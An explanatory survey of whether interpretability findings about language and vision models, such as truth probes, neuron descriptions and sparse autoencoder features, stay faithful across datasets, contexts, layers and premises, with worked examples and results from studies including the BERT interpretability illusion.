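# How faithful interpretability summaries of context-dependent neural network concepts can be

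## What a summary of a network's concepts claims

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Many of its findings are short summaries of something inside the network, for example that one direction represents truth or that one unit responds to mentions of coffee. Researchers usually derive such a summary from a limited set of inputs, but the network processes text of every kind, and its internal state for a given sentence depends heavily on what came before. The summary's faithfulness depends on whether it still holds across these other texts and contexts.

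### Activations, directions and concepts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer for one token position is an activation, written h(x) for an input x, and in large models it has thousands of entries. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this vector as a plain sum. After two layers it is

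h₂ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂)

where h₀ encodes the token itself, Attn is the contribution of a layer's attention step and MLP that of a small network that works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so it is the route by which context gets in. Context here means everything in the input that surrounds or precedes the item under study, including earlier text, instructions, an assigned role and the conversation so far.

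Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not any human language has a name for it. In their example, the word "bank" can mean a lender or a riverside depending on the sentence, but the concept "financial institution" should stay much the same wherever it appears. The definition requires the meaning to be stable but does not specify whether the network stores it in the same way each time.

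Neurons, the single entries of an activation, are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are vectors that combine many entries. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) links the popularity of this idea to a regularity in older word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came close to "man" minus "woman", as if a fixed step separated male from female. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch formalised the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* using counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the value of one concept. They connected it to measuring a concept and to steering, which means adding a direction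 to the activations to change behaviour.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) counts a concept as a direction if the step h(x′) − h(x) is a multiple of one fixed vector v for every counterfactual pair. The multiple must be positive if all the steps are to point the same way. This is stricter than separability. A concept may be easy to read off within each context and still fail the condition, because the step from false to true points a different way in each.

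Researchers disagree about how much of a network the hypothesis covers. In the strong version, all features are directions, but there are counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, in which some features are directions, can't be refuted because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

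To score an activation along a direction w, one takes the dot product w·h(x): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, and the usual linear kind converts the score into a probability with the logistic formula

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h(x) + b)))

Training chooses w and b so that the probe's output p is near 1 for labelled examples of the concept and near 0 for the others. When w·h(x) + b equals 0, p is 0.5, and when it equals 2, p is about 0.88. A frozen probe keeps the same w and b when researchers apply it to new contexts.

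A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature with its own strength on every token. A person or a language model then describes what the feature seems to mean.

Much of the evidence about such summaries is reported as one of two numbers. One is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed, so the scores still separate true statements from false ones. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no. If a context adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but the probe may start answering yes to everything.

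Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), 0 for (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Lee and colleagues point out that random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine near 0 between two concepts is weak evidence of anything. A cosine of 0.3 would be far from what chance would produce.

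### Faithfulness and the set of inputs

A summary of a network's concepts is a claim that a score s(x) tracks the value c(x) of a concept on a set S of inputs. The value c(x) might be 1 if the statement in x is true and 0 if it is false. The score is computed from the network's activations, for example as w·h(x). Descriptions in words have the same form. "This feature means coffee" is the claim that, on the inputs in S, the feature is active where the text concerns coffee and inactive elsewhere.

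Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give a definition with the tolerance written in. They treat an interpretation as a simplified causal model of the network's computation on a task S, and call it η-faithful if its output stays within an error η of the original across inputs in S. Carried over to a suitably scaled concept score, the condition is

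|s(x) − c(x)| ≤ η for every x in S

A summary that meets this standard on S also meets it on every part of S. This implies nothing about inputs outside S, however small η is. Calling a direction "the truth direction" without naming S therefore leaves out part of the claim.

In practice researchers mostly report averages. Under the definition Lee and colleagues propose, a feature is linearly represented in a given layer of a model if some linear map keeps the expected error over a given distribution of inputs at or below a tolerance ε. An average can hide a high error rate in rare contexts. If one kind of context makes up a share p of the inputs, an overall error rate of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/p within that context. A probe with 1 percent errors overall could be wrong about every statement made in role-play if role-play makes up 1 percent of the test set.

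There are general reasons to expect a summary to be less faithful outside S. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) points out that some simplifications depend on the inputs by construction. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are computed from one collection of texts, and activations on other texts may vary along directions that the analyst has discarded. Even a simplification that uses no data can match the network on familiar inputs and differ from it on unfamiliar ones.

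Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, concluded that a yes-or-no notion of faithfulness is of little use. An interpretation is an approximation and loses information, so a critic who looks long enough will find a counterexample. They called for grading faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. They also separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people.

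One of their guidelines, that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, is hard to apply to probes. The reason for it is that a faithful account has to cover the network's mistakes as well. But the c(x) used to train a truth probe is normally a human label. When the probe's output and the label differ, the probe may be bad, or it may have correctly detected that the network represents a falsehood as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, address this by testing on settled facts that the network very probably has right. The drawback is that many other properties coincide with truth on these facts, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

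### Why the same sentence can get a different reading

Suppose a truth probe is trained on short, isolated statements about a harbour town. One of the true statements, "The ferry leaves at noon", scores high. The same sentence later appears in a longer text and scores low. At least three quite different things could explain the low score.

A sentence may get a low score because the context has changed the fact it states. If a sentence gives the ferry's old departure time, and the text before it says "From May the ferry will leave two hours later," the sentence is now false and should score low. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes this with information states, in which the preceding sentences make each proposition true, false or undetermined, and the next sentence can change these values. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise expect that a model may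 update its beliefs for the length of a single interaction. When the fact has changed in this way, the summary is faithful, and any error comes from an evaluator who kept the old label.

The network's code for truth may instead have changed. Suppose the sentence now appears in a scene from a play, and the timetable is unchanged. The network still separates true from false statements about the town, but true statements now score lower along w than false ones. The frozen probe's AUROC drops to about 0, while a probe refitted on statements from the scene works well and has a direction close to −w. Herrmann and Levinstein would count this against uniformity, their requirement that one decoding scheme work across domains, because they treat the same dimension with its sign flipped as a different scheme. The code could also move to an unrelated direction, in which case the frozen probe would perform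 at about chance.

The remaining possibility is that the probe never separated truth from common belief, because in its training set every true statement was commonly believed and no false one was. The new passage reads, "Most visitors get this wrong. The ferry leaves at noon." The second sentence is true but few people believe it, so a direction that tracked common belief gives it a low score.

Measurement theory calls this last problem one of construct validity, or whether a score measures what it is named after. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies the idea to probes. Let T be the target concept and N a nuisance, a distinct attribute that may be correlated with T, each either 0 or 1. Klein compares the scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Under s₂, every positive case scores at least 1 and every negative case at most α, so both scores have an AUROC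 of 1, even though s₂ changes when only N changes. Ranking accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two scores, but discriminant evidence can, by showing whether the score changes when the nuisance varies and the target is held fixed.

Klein's nuisance is too weak to change the ranking, but a stronger one can reverse it. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the first for truth (1 or −1) and the second for common belief (2 or −2). In the training set, true statements sit at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). The difference between the two groups points along (1, 2), and using that direction as w gives true statements a score of 5 and false ones −5. Among visitors who believe the false statements and disbelieve the true ones, true statements sit at (1, −2) and score −3, while false ones sit at (−1, 2) and score 3. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0, as it did when the code was swapped.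 But here the network codes truth the same way in both settings, and the direction (1, 0) would separate true statements from false ones correctly in both.

A probe refitted in the new context succeeds whether the linear code has changed or the original probe missed a constant one, so its success doesn't show which happened. Fitting one linear probe on both contexts together is more informative. If that fails while separate probes succeed, the linear code has changed. If it works, a constant code was probably available and the original probe missed it, though the joint probe may have found some other property that coincides with truth in both contexts. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) stresses that a concept's subspace may not be uniquely determined, and that conclusions can depend on how it is estimated.

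Some of the ambiguity lies in the concept itself. If a character in the play has announced that the ferry sails at dawn, a low score for that sentence is correct for "true in the town" but wrong for "true in the play". Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, warn more generally, in terms of construct validity, that a direction that matches factuality in some contexts need not have that meaning in all of them. They compare this to earlier "interpretability illusions", such as one that researchers described in the language model BERT.

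### What a network represents and what it uses

A score can track a concept perfectly on S even if the network never uses what the score measures. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, the step from x to h(x), from its use, the step from h(x) to the output. By their criterion, the network uses the representation if replacing h(x) with an altered version changes the output in the way that the altered concept would predict. For example, a probe might recover from a middle layer that the ferry leaves at noon, while the network answers "When should I be at the quay?" using another copy of the departure time. The probe would then be faithful to what the network represents but would not explain the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithful" in the causal sense, for an interpretation that reflects the reasoning behind a prediction, so in the literature the word can refer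 either to what a network represents or to what it uses.

Neuroscientists make a finer version of the same distinction. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) lists four criteria for saying that a neural response represents a feature. The response is sensitive if it changes with the feature, and specific if it still does so when a second feature stays constant. It is invariant if changes in the second feature do not affect it, and functional if it causes behaviour. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) later expressed these criteria in information-theoretic terms and suggested using them for artificial networks too. By these criteria, a high AUROC establishes sensitivity, Klein's nuisance tests address specificity and invariance, and only an intervention can test functionality.

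Evidence from interventions also has limits. Barez and colleagues note that if researchers erase a concept from an activation and behaviour stays the same, the network may still have relied on the concept through a redundant copy. If adding a direction changes behaviour, it may do so through pathways the network does not normally use. A direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal. Causal claims must specify their set S, just as claims about probes must, because an intervention that changes the answer to a short prompt may not have the same effect far into a conversation.

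## Meanings that change from one dataset to another

Researchers have to propose what a neuron or direction means before they can test what it does. The most common way is to run a large collection of texts through the network, record how strongly each one activates the unit, and read the ten or twenty that activate it most. They then take whatever those texts share as the unit's meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the simplest way to explain a component's activation, and adds that the explanations are correlational, not causal.

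### How the search shapes the answer

Let D be the collection and v the direction. For a single neuron, v has a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. The researcher computes the score v·h(x) for every text x in D, sorts the texts by score, keeps the top k and looks for a property they share.

The result depends on D at each step. A kind of text missing from D can't appear in the list, however strongly it would activate the unit. The ranking is also relative, so a collection of questions always yields ten top questions, even if most news reports would score higher than any of them. With k = 10 and 200,000 texts, the description is based on 0.005 percent of the collection. Texts from one source also resemble each other in ways unrelated to v.

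Suppose a unit responds to hot liquids. In a collection of café reviews, the ten texts that activate it most would be about coffee, and in a collection of laboratory notes they would be about heated solvents. A description based on either list would be accurate for that collection but too narrow in general. A researcher who compared the two lists could work out the common meaning in this case, but often none is apparent.

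### The BERT experiment

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the search on four collections instead of one. These were 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They used BERT, a 2018 transformer that is small by today's standards, without further training. For each sentence, they took the final-layer activation, a list of 768 numbers, at a special token that represents the whole sentence.

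Among the Quora questions, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a band's new record contract. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

To see how common this was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Two people judged each set.

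| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four collections a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, after the researchers had merged those that meant the same thing.

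The random directions are the most troubling part of the result. If an arbitrary direction yields a convincing pattern as often as a neuron does, the pattern is no evidence that the network uses that neuron for a concept of its own. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gave no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the study could have missed a true difference of ten or even twenty percentage points between neurons and random directions. But the gap between either of them and the random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

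Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy, so the sentences that activate a direction most strongly come from a different region in each dataset. Second, the space is locally coherent. Sentences with nearby activations tend to resemble each other, so ten sentences from the same region will usually have something in common. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another reported 0.56.

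The evidence for local coherence is weaker than the evidence for separate regions. The researchers measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Directions with a pattern averaged 0.026, and those without one averaged 0.010. Both values are very low. The difference between them is statistically significant overall, but not at the 5 percent level in either Wikipedia collection alone. Local coherence probably contributes, but these results don't establish that it produces most of the patterns.

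A few unusual sentences also take up much of the lists. The 1 percent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all the top-ten places. The illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10 percent.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished three ways an activation space can represent a concept. A global concept becomes more frequent along one direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept forms a cluster and doesn't become steadily more frequent along any direction.

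An invented example shows how the three can mislead a reader of top sentences. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is the value of the neuron under study, which is 1, 2 or 3. The second is 0 for questions and 10 for news reports, so the two collections never overlap. The table gives the share of sentences that contain each concept as the neuron's value rises from 1 to 3.

| Concept | Among questions | Among news reports | Kind |
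|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10%, 30%, 50% | 10%, 30%, 50% | Global |
| Music | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5%, 5%, 5% | Dataset-level |
| Chess | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 90% | Local |

A reader would conclude that the neuron means music from the top questions, but chess from the top news reports. Chess appears there because a small cluster of chess sentences happens to lie at the far end of the neuron's activation range. Only negation is tied to the neuron in both collections, but it appears in just half of the top sentences and is easy to miss.

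The researchers found signs of global directions in BERT too. They divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Only 2 of the 120 possible orderings show such a trend, so chance alone would produce one 1.7 percent of the time. Between 23 and 30 percent of neuron–word pairs showed a trend within a single collection, and 1.9 percent showed one in all four. The latter figure would be about 0.5 percent if trends in different collections were unrelated, so some of these directions hold across collections. But fewer than one in ten of the trends in any single collection held in all the others.

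### Image classifiers and labelled concepts

Meanings also depend on the dataset when an algorithm assigns them, so annotators' imagination can't be the whole explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network using two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had already labelled the objects.

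The NetDissect method gives each neuron the label that best matches its activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels when the method used the ADE20k dataset than when it used Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers checked whether these neurons responded to both concepts, and found that the label from the other dataset usually scored below the method's threshold.

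A second method explained the network's predictions as weighted sums of labelled objects. The main concepts behind "corn field" included field and plant with ADE20k, but tire and dog with Pascal.

The third method, TCAV, finds a direction for each labelled concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions found with ADE20k and Pascal for each of 32 concepts. Both directions separated images with the concept from images without it, with average AUROCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, yet the average cosine similarity between them was below 0.1. The network could still code a concept the same way in both settings. The researchers suspected that differences between the datasets caused the low similarity. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

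They concluded that such explanations are usable only for images similar to those that produced them. They advised choosing a dataset close to the network's training data, but conceded that few labelled datasets exist. They tested each method in only one setting, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other networks.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Instead of labeling units, some analysts reduce a network's activations to a few dimensions, work out how the simplified network operates, and treat that as an explanation of the original. Friedman and colleagues tested this approach by running the simplified networks and comparing their outputs with those of the originals.

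Their main test case was a two-layer transformer they trained on strings of matched brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Its second attention step does this by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. The better the match, the more information flows from that position.

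The researchers simplified this step in three ways. The first projected the keys and queries onto the few directions that captured most of the variation in 1,000 training strings. The second sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. The third used no data and gave all the attention to the best-matching key.

On bracket patterns from the training set with different bracket types, the projected version made nearly the same predictions as the original using only four of 32 dimensions. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the projected and clustered versions differed from it considerably. There was also a gap on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original got about 75 percent of predictions right. Even an eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. An analyst who relied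 on the simpler version would have underestimated what the network could do.

The third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting. So matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input didn't guarantee matching it on another.

The first kind of gap probably arises because methods of this type keep the features that vary most, which may not be the ones that matter on new inputs. The reduced keys and queries still showed whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but they blurred the exact depth. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates the same effect in a small example. Two principal components preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four components.

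Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection on four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention unit that copies such words reduced agreement on them to 75 percent in Java and as little as 61 percent in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

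### Whether more varied text solves the problem

More text of the same kind would not have corrected the description of neuron 221. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why with a guarantee borrowed from learning theory. Suppose a researcher compares a neuron with every concept in a list C, using n random inputs, and measures how often the two agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured agreement is within

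√( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. But the "true value" is the agreement on the distribution that supplied the inputs. A million more Quora questions would make the match with song meanings more certain for Quora questions and leave it just as uncertain for novels.

More varied text is a better remedy. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that their work on the language models GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid the BERT illusion for two reasons. First, they drew their texts from the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other sources. Each of the 50 sets of top texts they examined came from at least two of these sources, and 46 came from three or more. Second, they studied only next-token neurons, whose output weights line up with one particular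 word, so that the neuron raises that word's probability.

The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on a search. The claim that a neuron promotes the word "go" comes from the network's weights, which are the same for every input. But it covers only the neuron's effect on the output, not when the neuron becomes active. To learn when it does, Neo and colleagues still relied on 20 top texts per neuron, which the language model GPT-4 used to describe the contexts in which earlier attention units activate it. When GPT-4 used these descriptions to predict the units' activity on new texts from the Pile, the average score for the largest GPT-2 model they tested was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. They acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text, and that they did not study weaker activations. Also, most neurons and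 directions aren't tied to a single word.

Later work has extended the BERT result to newer tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, much like the patterns along random directions in BERT. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends confirming an explanation on several datasets. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, calls for explanations that predict when a model will succeed and fail.

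van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far the choice of corpus affects the scores that researchers now use to grade descriptions of SAE features. They used the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. Their reliability measure is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Across two language models and four kinds of score, reliability between corpora ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. A feature for programming syntax may deserve a different score on Wikipedia, but scores were also unreliable between the Pile and general web text, which are much alike.

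Much of this instability is sampling noise rather than a repeat of the BERT illusion, since results from two random draws of examples from the same corpus often differed just as much. Automatic measures showed that the descriptions stayed similar in wording and meaning, even where their scores changed. The choice of corpus did determine which features researchers could study. In the smaller model, 258 of the sampled features were active in the Pile texts, but only 215 in the Wikipedia texts.

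A newer approach is to test words directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a corpus. *From Input to Output* (2026) examines an SAE feature with 45 published examples, most of them showing the word "the". When the researchers ran the model's whole vocabulary through short template sentences, 22 tokens that weren't in the examples also activated the feature. Together with related words in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggested that the feature responds to expressions of place. Short templates can't show how the feature behaves deep inside a long document.

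## How preceding text, layer and instructions move truth directions

The collections in the BERT experiment differed in subject and style, so a description based on one could easily fail on the others. Truth allows a cleaner test because researchers can keep a sentence such as "Paris is in France" the same while changing the text before it, the layer they read or the instruction around it. If a network had a single truth direction, none of these changes should alter it.

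### Three ways to find the direction

The simplest method is a difference of means. Researchers average the activations of true statements, average those of false statements and subtract:

θ = (mean of h(x) over true x) − (mean of h(x) over false x)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this difference as a probe and found that the probe carried over between topics and sentence structures. Logistic regression uses the same labels but chooses the direction whose probabilities best fit them, so it may rely on a dimension along which activations barely vary, as long as that dimension separates the labels.

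Both methods need people to supply the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to do without them. For each yes–no question they write one statement that answers yes and one that answers no, so exactly one of the two is true. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and likewise for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a probe whose probabilities for the two statements, p⁺ and p⁻, make this loss as small as possible on average:

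(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is 0 when the probe assigns one of the statements a probability of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the confidence loss, a probe could reach a loss of 0 by outputting 0.5 for every statement, and without the consistency loss it could do so by always outputting 0.

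The CCS loss doesn't determine which side of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which gave the method a little outside information. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" included an early test of context, which placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the CCS probe went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS is robust comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

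The weakness of CCS is that any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair satisfies its loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two statements, so the method works only if the next most prominent difference is knowledge. That difference could instead be, for example, which answer most people would give.

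### Negation and depth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier classifier that used labels. They found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. For instance, the labelled classifier did not generalise from ordinary statements to negated versions of the same statements. They also argued that, even if language models have beliefs, such a probe may find a property that only coincides with truth.

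Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements by proposing two directions instead of one. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account then amounts to

h(x) ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is an average activation, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a polarity-dependent one, which reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum t_G + t_P. A classifier that isolates t_G should work for both kinds of statement, and theirs distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy and detected more realistic lies with 95 percent.

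That analysis covered a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), mainly using the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their simplest task, F0, has statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and F1 has negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onward, probes trained on F0 separated true from false F0 statements almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on F1 was close to 0, so they ranked true negated statements below false ones. From the middle layers onward, they worked on both tasks.

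The two directions changed in importance over the same layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in activations and t_G about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 percent. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. The formula predicts the reversal because, if the two directions are at right angles, a probe along t_G + t_P separates negated statements by an amount proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is negative when t_P is longer.

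In these tasks, the product τ·p indicates whether the city is in the country. It is 1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Australia. An early-layer probe may be very good at detecting matching places and be mistaken for a truth probe because every matching statement in F0 is true. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the network's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

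### When a premise should change the score

A probe's output should sometimes change with context, as when a new timetable makes the ferry's old departure time false. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes respond to relevant text and ignore irrelevant text.

Each of their tests puts a premise Q before a hypothesis H. To negate a sentence, they call it "incorrect" instead of inserting "not", because "four children are not playing in some water" still implies that there are four children. Let p(h) be the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone, p(h; q⁺) its probability after a premise that the text calls correct, and p(h; q⁻) its probability after one that the text calls incorrect. The premise effect is

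PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Four error scores measure other changes as multiples of this effect:

- E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|, where q̃ is a corrupted premise with random letters in place of its own.
- E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|, where q′ is an unrelated premise.
- E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}, which is above 0 if denying the premise moves the score the same way as affirming it.
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|, which is above 0 if it matters whether the text affirms or denies the premise.

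E1 and E2 should both be 0. E3 and E4 correspond to two defensible ways of treating a denied premise. E3 should be low if the model accepts the text's denial. If the model instead relies on its own knowledge of whether the premise is true, it should make no difference whether the text affirms or denies the premise, so E4 should be low. No probe can have low values for both, since the definitions imply that E3 + E4 is at least 1.

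Suppose the hypothesis is "The last ferry has gone", and no ferry sails after ten in the evening. The following probabilities are invented.

| Text before the hypothesis | Probability | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | |
| "It is past midnight" is correct | 0.80 | PE = 0.30 |
| A string of random letters is correct | 0.65 | E1 = 0.5 |
| "The harbour office has a green door" is correct | 0.44 | E2 = 0.2 |
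| "It is past midnight" is incorrect | 0.59 | E3 = 0.3, E4 = 0.7 |

The rise of 0.30 is justified because the premise settles the question. The changes of 0.15 and 0.06 are not justified, because neither text is related to ferries. The last row fits neither way of treating a denied premise. A reader who believed the text would not go above 0.50, and one who already knew it was past midnight would stay at 0.80.

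Schouten and colleagues used school science questions from the EntailmentBank dataset and picture descriptions from the SNLI dataset. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise. The models were Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b, one of them tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the results for logistic regression at its most accurate layer in Llama2-7b, next to the model's choice between the words "correct" and "incorrect".

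| Data | Source of the score | Accuracy after affirmed premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Probe trained without premises | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science | Probe trained with premises | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Science | Model's own output | 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Pictures | Probe trained without premises | 85% | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
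| Pictures | Probe trained with premises | 95% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Pictures | Model's own output | 62% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 1.35 |

The science probe was trained without premises, but its output still depended on them. It gave an average probability of 0.78 to hypotheses that followed from an affirmed premise and 0.24 to those that contradicted one. The researchers found no probe in any layer that was both better than chance and insensitive to premises. The direction found on isolated sentences therefore doesn't represent a prior belief that stays fixed when premises are added.

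But an E1 of 1.04 means that random letters typically moved this probe about as far as a relevant premise did. The equivalent probe in the larger model, Llama2-13b, was no better, with an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45. Training with premises roughly halved E1 in the smaller model, but part of that gain came from a larger denominator. The denominator is the premise effect on hypotheses that followed from the premise, which grew from 0.28 to 0.42. That increase alone would have cut E1 from 1.04 to about 0.7.

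Some of the sensitivity to "unrelated" science premises may be justified. Schouten and colleagues took these premises from sentences that another system had ranked as possibly relevant, and a few are relevant. For example, a premise about clouds and dust blocking visible light accompanies a question about why fog reduces visibility. In the picture data, the unrelated premise describes a different picture, so this problem doesn't arise, yet E2 is no lower there.

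The picture data have a different weakness. The wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label, so a probe can learn word patterns without access to the picture. This may explain why denying a premise raised the average probability of the hypotheses it supported to 0.75, while affirming the premise raised that probability only to 0.67.

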